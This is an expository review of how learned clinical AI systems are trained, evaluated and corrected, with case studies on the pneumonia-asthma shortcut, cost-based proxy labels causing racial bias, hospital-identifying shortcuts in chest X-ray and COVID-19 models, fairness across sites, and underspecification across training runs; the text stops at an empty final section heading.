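# Predicting and controlling what learned clinical AI systems do

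## What a learned clinical system is and what it means to predict it

A learned clinical AI system is software that uses a model fitted to the records of earlier patients to estimate something about a new patient, such as the chance of dying from an infection or whether a scan shows a tumour. The system also includes the parts around the model, such as the cut-off that turns a score into an alert, the screen a doctor reads, and any checks that can withhold an answer. Nobody writes down how the system should respond to each patient, but its developer still has to say in advance how it will behave, and an assessor, who may work for a hospital or a regulator, has to judge whether the developer is right.

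Hand-written clinical software is easier to predict and control than a learned system. A specialist decides, for example, that anyone with pneumonia and very low blood pressure belongs in hospital, and a programmer enters the rule. Anyone can then read the rule to see what the program will do with such a patient, and if the rule is wrong, the mistake is confined to one line. In a learned system, the developer chooses the example cases, the answers to imitate and the general form of the model, and a learning algorithm determines the rest.

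Learned and expert-built systems differ in where their behaviour comes from, but they may be equally accurate. Chapman and Haug (1999), in *Comparing expert systems for identifying chest x-ray reports that support pneumonia*, compared two programs that experts had built with two that had learned from data. The learned pair did as well as the expert-built pair, and all four did as well as a physician. Learned models can also be readable. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, had a program search hospital records for if–then rules about pneumonia. One of the rules, which a doctor could have written, predicts high risk for any patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 60.

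### From patient records to a decision

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), from the same University of Pittsburgh project, gives an unusually plain account of how training works. The researchers wanted to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They had records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, with 46 facts about each patient, such as age, history of asthma and blood chemistry. They set aside a random 30% of the patients (4,352) for a held-out test, which uses cases from the same source that played no part in training, and trained on the other 9,847.

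Each case needs a label, the recorded answer the model has to reproduce. Here the label was 1 if the patient died in hospital and 0 if they survived.

One of the eight models was a neural network, made of connected units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a smooth curve. It had 63 inputs, eight units in the middle and one output. There were more inputs than the 46 facts because 17 facts were entered twice, once as a number and once as a category. The network had about 600 weights, which are its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

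A loss function scores how wrong the current weights are. For a network of this least-squares type it is

loss = average over all training patients of (predicted risk − label)²

If a patient died and the network had predicted a risk of 0.2, that patient adds 0.64 to the sum; at 0.9, the same patient would add only 0.01. The formula includes whether each patient lived or died, but not why. The algorithm calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Cooper and colleagues ran 20,000 passes through the training cases, which took about a day on a workstation of the time.

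The finished network returns a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold for acting on it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that this threshold should come from the harms of the two possible mistakes rather than from a statistical optimum. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Choosing extensive surgery at a risk of 10% or more means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one needed to treat a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so the same model with the same weights could lead to different treatment for the same patient.

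Most clinical products fall into a few types, which all go through some version of this sequence. A risk score, like the pneumonia network, turns a patient's record into a probability. An image classifier turns pixels into a category, such as "suspicious" or "harmless" for a skin lesion. In the usual design, described in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) glossary, small filters slide across the image to pick out edges and textures, which later layers combine into larger patterns. A language model takes in text and produces text. It learns largely by predicting the next word of existing documents, so the labels come from the documents themselves. Many language products are built on a foundation model, a large general model that the developer adapts by further training. This model often comes from another company, and the product's developer did not choose most of the cases that shaped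 its behaviour.

### The usual measures of accuracy

Suppose a system raises an alert when its score reaches the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom it raises an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it raises no alert. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

The other two common measures use the model's scores without applying a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about one in five should have the condition. A model can do well on one measure and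 badly on the other. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its risks by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for the larger operation.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, can be very misleading when most patients do well. Ambrosino and colleagues set a ratio for how many times worse it is to miss a patient who will die than to hospitalise one who will live, and had their program choose a new set of rules for each ratio. The table shows three of their results, recalculated for the 4,352 test patients, of whom 451 died, treating a "high risk" prediction as an alert.

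| Cost of a missed death, relative to a false alert | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Deaths among patients predicted low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 6.4% | 99.5% | 61.7% | 422 of 4,305 |
| 10 | 73.6% | 80.5% | 72.8% | 25.5% | 88 of 2,926 |
| 30 | 44.6% | 96.7% | 38.6% | 15.4% | 15 of 1,521 |

The most accurate rule set missed 422 of the 451 deaths. It scored well because nearly nine in ten patients survived. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients predicted to be at low risk. The bottom row corresponds to that target, and more than half of all predictions there are wrong.

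### The pneumonia and asthma case

Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the team did not use them on patients. On the data described above, the network's AUROC was about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. On the project's second dataset, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

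The warning came from one of the rule learner's rules, under which pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals tended to admit them at once, often straight to intensive care. That care worked so well that fewer of them died.

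So the models had reproduced their labels correctly, and the danger came from how the hospital planned to use the predictions. A low predicted risk would have been a reason to send the patient home without the treatment that had made the risk low. Caruana notes that an insurer who only wants to forecast deaths could use the same prediction without harm. Asthma acted here as what researchers call a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label for reasons unrelated to the disease.

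The held-out test could not have exposed this problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same intensive care, so the asthma pattern would have helped a model's score. Cooper and colleagues had stated the assumption their work relied on, that a patient with a very low risk of death under hospital treatment would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption fails for people with asthma, but the researchers had records only of hospital patients, and they judged that a trial randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would be unethical.

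The team knew it could repair the network by retraining it without asthma patients, removing the asthma input, or relabeling every asthma patient as a death. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but an expert could correct it by changing one weight. The team rejected the network because it might have learned other such patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suggest, for example, that pregnant women may also have received aggressive treatment, and that the network might therefore have recommended sending them home. The team went ahead only with models that people could read.

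They had only inferred from the rule learner that the network had learned the asthma pattern, though the inference was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate readable model to the same records. It showed the asthma effect again and also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and intensive care explained these patterns too, but had not confirmed it.

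Caution may have meant giving up better care. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used the second dataset, which included patients whom doctors had treated at home. A neural network again predicted best on the 686 test cases. The researchers, Caruana among them, estimated that because the disease is so common and costly, even small gains in prediction would probably improve care significantly. They based this estimate on past records and stated assumptions, and it does not show how much hidden patterns like the asthma one would have offset the gain.

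### Four things one may want to predict

A developer who promises that a system's behaviour is predictable may mean its average accuracy in a population, its accuracy at a given site or in a subgroup, its output for one patient, or its behaviour on untested kinds of input. The pneumonia models performed very differently on these.

Average accuracy was easy to predict. When all eight models labeled the same fraction of patients as likely survivors, anywhere from 10% to 60%, their error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The network's error rate also varied little across random splits of the data. When it labeled 60% of patients as likely survivors, an average of 2.9% of those patients died, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points over 11 trials.

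None of this gives the error rate at a hospital outside the original 78, or among people with asthma who stay at home. A random split puts patients from the same hospitals in both the training and test sets. Measuring performance elsewhere requires external validation, a test on patients from a different location, period or setting. ADNEX underwent external validation. Its developers used patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the AUROC of 0.91 comes from women recruited between 2015 and 2019. That AUROC is still an average over everyone in the newer group.

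The pneumonia models agree much less about individual patients. Cooper and colleagues compared five of them, setting each to list half of the patients as survivors. Of the patients who later died, 99 were on at least one model's list, including 50 on exactly one list and only 14 on all five. Someone who knew only the error rates could not have predicted which patients a given model would wrongly list as survivors. These five models came from different methods, but a single training procedure can also produce many models that test equally well and behave differently elsewhere, which is called underspecification.

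Prediction is harder still for kinds of input that were never tested, and these can look ordinary. The pneumonia database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, so Caruana and colleagues found no patient in it with a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital sent the model a true reading of 80, that value would not have appeared in the training or test data. The model would still return a risk, but its test score would have no bearing on whether to believe it.

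### What counts as control

Controlling a learned system means changing one behaviour as intended without changing others. The asthma problem is a convenient test of both parts of this definition.

The readable model of 2015 is a generalized additive model with some pairwise terms. It builds a patient's risk, on the log-odds scale, as a sum:

log-odds of death = baseline + one term for each feature + terms for selected pairs of features

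Each single-feature term is a curve that an expert can inspect and edit. The expert can set the asthma term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues note that removing a term does not bias the predictions as a whole, because every term averages zero over the training patients. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) sets the asthma term to zero, so that a history of asthma no longer lowers the predicted risk. It describes this edit as conservative, since one might argue that the risk should be higher than average.

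The expert's change affects only the term the expert edited, which isn't enough to make the model safe for people with asthma. The terms for chronic lung disease and chest pain remain, and they still lower the predicted risk for an asthma patient who has either. The database can't confirm the corrected risk, because it includes nobody with asthma and pneumonia whom doctors treated at home.

Retraining gives weaker control. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that adding a feature closely correlated with asthma and retraining would probably correct the direction of the asthma effect. But Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features can also change the curves for the remaining ones. In the neural network, hundreds of weights jointly produce every patient's score, so any retraining to fix the asthma effect could also shift predictions for patients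 without asthma. In Caruana's later view, deleting the troublesome variables from the data doesn't solve the problem either; he would keep them and edit what the model learned from them.

### Locked and updated models

An assessor's findings about a system apply to the model as it was on the day of the test. A locked model's parameters stay fixed after release, so a locked risk score or image classifier always returns the same output for the same input. Its accuracy can still fall if the patients, scanners or treatments change.

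A continually updated model goes on learning from new data after release. The FDA glossary defines it as a model that may produce different outputs for the same input before and after a change. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and the developer has to predict how updates will change the model as well as how the current version will behave. The system's own advice can also affect the new data. If doctors gave intensive care to every patient whom a pneumonia model marked as high risk, more of those patients would survive, and a model retrained on their outcomes could learn to classify similar patients as low risk.

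## Choosing the outcome and the training data

Training lowers the loss by using any pattern in the data that helps, including patterns no doctor would accept as evidence. Developers determine which patterns are available when they choose the label the model must predict and the patients whose records it learns from. The pneumonia models treated asthma as protective because their label was whether patients died when given hospital care. Developers can foresee much of this behaviour if they examine the label and where the cases came from.

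### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Developers often have no record of the outcome they care about, so they use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. American health systems, for example, use commercial software to pick patients for care-management programs, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The software should find the patients with the greatest medical need, but one widely used product predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

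Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had unusually full access to this product and could see its inputs, scores and training label, as well as what later happened to the patients. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

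The software read one year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, and predicted total medical spending in the next year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, spending in the next year was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

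The label explains the difference. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport and time off work, and to distrust and discrimination within health care. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts spending accurately will underrate how ill Black patients are, and improving its predictions of spending would not fix this. Leaving race out of the inputs could not prevent the problem, because the disparity was in the spending data the model was trained to predict.

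The researchers simulated the effect on selection by replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure is the result of these manual swaps, and no retrained model reached it.

### What relabeling achieved

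The researchers then trained three new models on their own data, keeping the inputs and method the same and changing only the label. The table shows what each model captured among the 3% of held-out patients it scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
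| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the patients selected, but the model trained on chronic conditions found fewer of the expensive patients. That matters to a health system that runs the program partly to save money. All three labels are defensible, and each model predicted the other models' outcomes reasonably well, so a developer could not have learned from ordinary accuracy figures how different the selected groups would be.

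The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health and cost. With the rest of the software unchanged, the new label cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Relabeling is the best-supported correction in this section, but the new label is also a proxy. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed conditions, so people who seldom see a doctor may still appear healthier than they are. None of the three labels measures how much a patient would gain from the program. The health systems assume that the neediest patients gain the most.

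Doctors at this hospital corrected the scores only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level.

### How the hospital becomes a clue

In medical imaging, labels often come from radiologists' written reports, which software scans for mentions of a disease, so the same label can mean different things in different places. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used chest X-rays from three American sources. The software labelled an image from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York as pneumonia if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) images had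 stricter labels. Mount Sinai also X-rayed many inpatients who were too unstable to leave the ward. As a result, the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH.

A gap like that rewards a model for recognising the hospital, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 images from each of two hospitals. At hospital A, 300 images show pneumonia, and at hospital B only 10 do. A model that can tell the hospitals apart, and nothing else, gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low one. A tie counts as half a success in the AUROC, so the pairs of positive and negative images add up as follows:

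- positive from A, negative from B: 300 × 990 = 297,000 pairs, all ranked correctly
- both from the same hospital: (300 × 700) + (10 × 990) = 219,900 pairs, all tied
- positive from B, negative from A: 10 × 700 = 7,000 pairs, all ranked wrongly

AUROC = (297,000 + 219,900 ÷ 2) ÷ 523,900 ≈ 0.78

Within either hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUROC is 0.50. A random held-out sample of the pooled data would again give an AUROC of about 0.78, and a developer who looked only at that number would think the model could detect pneumonia.

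Zech and colleagues found the same thing on real data. Ranking the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The network they trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. Networks trained and tested at a single hospital scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH. So pooling hardly changed how well the network ranked patients within either hospital, and the much higher pooled score probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

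To test this explanation, they assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, with half of each set from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of patients. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The researchers trained a neural network on each set and tested it on pooled images from both hospitals, then on images from a group of Indiana hospitals whose data had not been used in training.

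| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, pooled test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on the balanced set scored worst on the pooled test and best in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia; the balanced network's confidence interval ran from 0.645 to 0.819. Still, all four unbalanced networks did significantly worse in Indiana than on the pooled test, and the balanced one did not.

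### Why a developer can't simply crop the clue out

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because the network could identify it from most individual regions of a typical NIH image. In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang and colleagues trained a network that picked the right one of four hospital collections 73% of the time from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the image.

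Training at a single hospital doesn't solve the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell ward images from emergency-department images without error. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The emergency department's images were also stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they inspected the images by hand.

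Some shortcuts hold at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube, which, as in the asthma example, reflects care the patient has already received. The network might then score well at every hospital but miss collapsed lungs in untreated emergency patients.

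### COVID-19 and the nearly perfect shortcut

Early in the pandemic, several groups built COVID-19 detectors using images of infected patients from one source and images of everyone else from another. In the two-hospital example, A would have only positives and B only negatives, so a model that recognised the source would score a perfect 1.0.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced the approach. They combined 408 COVID-19 images, which other researchers had gathered mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with 112,120 older NIH images. Their networks did very well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Simpler models failed in the same way, and stricter labels for the Spanish images did not close the gap.

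The researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output, to find suspicious features, and then altered them. When they swapped the left–right markers between one positive and one negative image, the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold, and the positive image's fell about 280-fold. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the COVID-19 images tended to be positioned that way.

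The networks did respond partly to disease. When DeGrave and colleagues used a second kind of network to make negative images look positive, it clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does, and also changed the markers and borders. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the detectors' performance. They also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either was correlated with COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a detector could use it and still pass an external test.

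### Adding hospitals and balancing them

A common remedy is to collect data from more places. Compton and colleagues tested it using four public chest X-ray collections and nine labels. They trained one network on data from one hospital and another on data from that hospital plus a second, then tested both networks on images from both hospitals. These conditions favoured the remedy, because the added data came from the test hospital missing from the first network's training data.

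Each network was judged by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy in whichever of four groups it did worst. The groups were the patients with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals. Adding the second hospital's data to the training set lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons.

The two-hospital example suggests why. A network that partly bases its predictions on the hospital will do better on A's positives and B's negatives, and worse on A's negatives and B's positives. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases. For most diseases, the damage was worse when the added hospital had a lower rate of the disease than the original one, as B does. Extra data almost always helped the network detect enlarged hearts, which are easier to detect, but often made it worse at detecting pneumonia.

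Worst-group accuracy depends on the cut-off as well as on how well a network ranks patients, and for pneumonia the median was only 0.16. A developer who chose a separate cut-off for each hospital might see less harm. But AUROC measured within each hospital, which Zech and colleagues reported, can stay steady while one group's accuracy falls sharply at the cut-off doctors use.

To balance the data, the developer discards images until the disease is equally common at both hospitals, so that recognising the hospital no longer helps the model predict the disease. In the 47 comparisons where adding a second hospital's data had made results worse, balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45. But the balanced data beat the single hospital's data in only 33, so in the other 14 the developer would have done at least as well without the second hospital. In the 61 comparisons where the extra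 data had helped, balancing made results worse in 26.

Balancing probably does harm because it discards data. To match hospital A's rate of 30%, hospital B could keep its 10 positives and only 23 of its 990 negatives, which leaves 33 images out of 1,000. When Compton and colleagues held the size of the training set constant, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 16% of all comparisons instead of about 27%. They did not test the alternative of keeping every image and weighting some more heavily.

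Balancing disease rates across hospitals may not be enough, even when no data is lost. It removes the overall link between hospital and disease, but the two can still be related among images that look alike, and a network can use that relationship. A developer therefore can't choose the training data from disease rates alone. They have to train on one hospital, on both, and on a balanced mixture, and compare the results group by group.

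### Training a model to ignore a clue

A developer can also leave the mix of patients unchanged and penalise the model for using a particular clue. The usual method is adversarial training. The developer trains a second network to predict the clue from what the model has computed, and trains the model to make that prediction fail.

Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, applied this to the direction of the X-ray beam. Technicians often use the front-to-back view for patients too ill to stand, so a network can use the view, rather than the lungs, as a clue to how sick a patient is. The adversarial network predicted pneumonia at an outside hospital better than both an ordinary network and earlier methods for dealing with such clues.

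The method handles only clues that the developer has thought of and recorded. It also fails when every COVID-19 image comes from one source and every other image from another, because source and disease are then the same variable in the training data. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a network forced to ignore the source would also have to ignore the disease. No algorithm can fix that dataset, so the developer has to collect another.

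### What models infer about patients unasked

Some clues are properties of the patient. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) found that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from medical images far better than radiologists can. Networks can also read age and sex. Leaving these facts out of the inputs therefore does not keep them from the model, and a developer cannot crop them out of an image as they could a marker.

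In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or to identify images with no findings. To see what else a network had learned, they retrained only its last layer to predict age, sex or race, and it predicted all three well.

The networks from which demographic information was easiest to extract also tended to have the largest differences between groups in how often they missed disease. These differences were as large as 30 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80 or more. For age and the "no finding" task, the correlation was 0.82. This fits the explanation that the demographic information caused the differences, but doesn't prove it, because a network may carry such information without using it.

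Correction worked well in Boston. Yang and colleagues tried five methods, including adversarial training and giving more weight to underrepresented groups. The share of enlarged hearts that ordinary networks missed differed by about 20 percentage points between the two age groups. The best corrected networks closed that gap with almost no loss of AUROC.

On the "no finding" task, networks with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, so a predicted risk of 20% was more likely to correspond to different actual rates in different groups. Earlier mathematical work had shown that a model generally can't equalise both error rates and calibration. Average precision, which reflects the share of a model's alerts that are correct, also fell.

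The correction also didn't reliably work at new hospitals. In every combination of task and patient group, networks with a higher AUROC in Boston had a higher AUROC elsewhere. But in 5 of the 16 combinations, networks that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was weak. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, however, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98.

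A fair model can become unfair when it is used at a new hospital, even if nobody changes it. A network trained at Stanford wrongly declared ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, and the network was now significantly more likely to miss illness in women than in men.

Yang and colleagues found that networks that carried less demographic information were often the fairest at new sites. A developer can measure this information before release without any outside data, and choosing a network that carries less of it improves the odds of a fair result at the next hospital. The developer still has to measure error rates at that hospital before promising that they are equal.

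### Recording where the data came from

All of these corrections require information about each case. Researchers need to know the hospital for balancing, the clue for adversarial training, and the patient's age, sex or race for the fairness methods. DeGrave and colleagues therefore call for researchers to publish such details routinely. A useful record would also include the department, the scanner, the date, any processing of the image, and how the label was produced. Zech and colleagues could explain their network's behaviour at Mount Sinai only after working out which department used which scanner.

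Recording provenance does not itself change what a model learns or affect its accuracy, so it is useful only if a developer acts on the records. Software can do some of the work of using them on large collections. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a free set of tools that standardises X-rays, summarises a collection and suggests which images a person should check.

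Another approach tests a collection of images for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models built to respond to particular clues, such as an image's sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate positive from negative cases better than chance, the clue is available as a shortcut. The test found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an open COVID-19 collection that computer scientists assembled, but neither in three collections that medical professionals curated.

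A clean result applies only to the clues that somebody tested and to the collection as it was tested. One of the three clean collections was BIMCV, from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues had combined COVID-19 images from BIMCV with negative images from an older collection in the same region, expecting few shortcuts. The networks they trained on this mixture also did well on held-out images but poorly on images from elsewhere.

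## Training, and why equally accurate models differ

Even after a developer has chosen the label and the patients, the data don't determine which model training produces. A modern neural network often has more weights than there are training cases, and very different sets of weights can give almost the same loss. Each training run returns one of these sets. A hospital that receives one locked model can't see that a second run would have predicted a different risk for the same patient.

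### The set of near-equal models

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, define the set of models that a developer could equally well have released. For a chosen form of model, such as a neural network of a given size, the set contains

every model f for which loss(f) ≤ lowest loss of any model of that form + ε

The loss is measured on test cases, and ε is a margin too small to matter in practice. If models in this set behave differently on other kinds of cases, the training procedure is underspecified.

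D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with an epidemic model that has two parameters: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, so we can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. The three invented settings below fit the same early counts. The last column follows from the model's equations if almost everyone is susceptible at the start.

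| β | D | Early growth rate | Share of population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 days | 0.2 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 5 days | 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 | 30% |

In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, forecasts of the peak differed by orders of magnitude depending on the value of D at which the training algorithm started its search.

Training a clinical model involves more of these arbitrary choices. The random seed, a number that starts the software's random number generator, sets a network's initial weights and the order in which it receives the training cases. The algorithm adjusts the weights after each small batch of cases, so a different order leads to different final weights. Logistic regression with a standard solver, however, produces the same model from the same data whatever the seed. The developer also picks a learning algorithm and a tuning criterion,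 the score used to choose settings such as the depth of a decision tree.

When a training procedure is underspecified, one accurate model may use a shortcut while another ignores it, and changing only the random seed can change which one training produces. The asthma case was different because any accurate model was likely to learn the misleading pattern.

### Identical training, different behaviour

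Earlier researchers had described sets of models with nearly equal accuracy, but D'Amour and colleagues gave the first full account of what such sets mean for systems in use. They trained the same model several times, changing only details such as the random seed, and confirmed that the trained versions scored similarly on a held-out test. They then ran stress tests to check performance under specific conditions, which an average score does not reveal.

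One experiment used ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their random starting point for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Their AUROCs varied significantly more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. The researchers' comparison accounted for the new camera's smaller sample, which had 287 images against 3,712 in the standard test.

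The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), ten networks that classify skin conditions had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy varied more within some skin types. Chance could easily explain the result for one of the two types with the largest variation. It was a less likely explanation for the other, which had 798 images (p = 0.03), but the paper calls the analysis exploratory. Trained laypeople had estimated the skin types from photographs, possibly with errors. The paper describes both imaging systems as research precursors to medical products.

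In the third clinical experiment, researchers trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead from the records of 703,782 American veterans. They used five random seeds for each of three designs, and all 15 networks scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on the standard test. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The timing and choice of tests partly reflect hospital routine, so the predictions of a network that relied only on the patient's physiology should have changed little.

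The scores fell and spread further apart. Of two networks that differed only in their seed, one reacted far more strongly than the other, and most of the decisions that changed in one did not change in the other. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time stamps did equally well on the standard test, so networks could learn to rely on the time stamps but did not need to.

Choosing the highest scorer from a set of near-equal models doesn't reliably solve the problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a genetic score for eye pressure, all with similar accuracy in British participants. A version's performance in that group was only weakly correlated with its performance in non-British participants (rank correlation 0.135). The developer therefore has to repeat the stress tests after every retraining, even if the data and code are the same.

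### Fifty repetitions of one X-ray model

A model's prediction for the same patient can vary from one training run to another, even when the camera and patient population stay the same. In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) trained CheXNet 50 times on the same 78,468 NIH chest X-rays. CheXNet's developers had reported that it detected pneumonia as well as radiologists did. Every run started from the same weights and used the same settings, and only the order of the training images changed.

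Each of the 50 networks then estimated the probability of each of 14 findings on 22,433 test images. For the same finding on the same image, the highest of the 50 probabilities was on average about 12 times the lowest, based on a mean natural logarithm of 2.45 for the ratio. The table shows this ratio for three of the findings, also calculated from the average logarithms.

| Finding | Average AUROC | Width of the range holding about 95% of AUROCs | Highest probability ÷ lowest, for one image | Average gap between an image's highest and lowest percentile rank |
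|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.760 | 0.023 | 6 | 45 points |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.883 | 0.004 | 11 | 31 points |
| Collapsed lung | 0.873 | 0.012 | 24 | 47 points |

AUROC can stay steady because it averages over many pairs of images. If one run ranks a sick patient too low and another makes the same mistake with a different patient, their AUROCs may be equal.

The ratios often overstate the variation seen in practice because they compare the extremes of 50 runs. Two runs picked at random would usually differ less. Many of the probabilities were also tiny. The average predicted probability of pneumonia was 1.2%, with a typical standard deviation between runs of 0.4 percentage points. A shift that small may not change a diagnosis, but it matters if the hospital uses the scores to decide which images a radiologist reads first. One image ranked anywhere from the 48th to the 95th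 percentile for pneumonia, depending on the run.

### Mistaking a lucky seed for a better method

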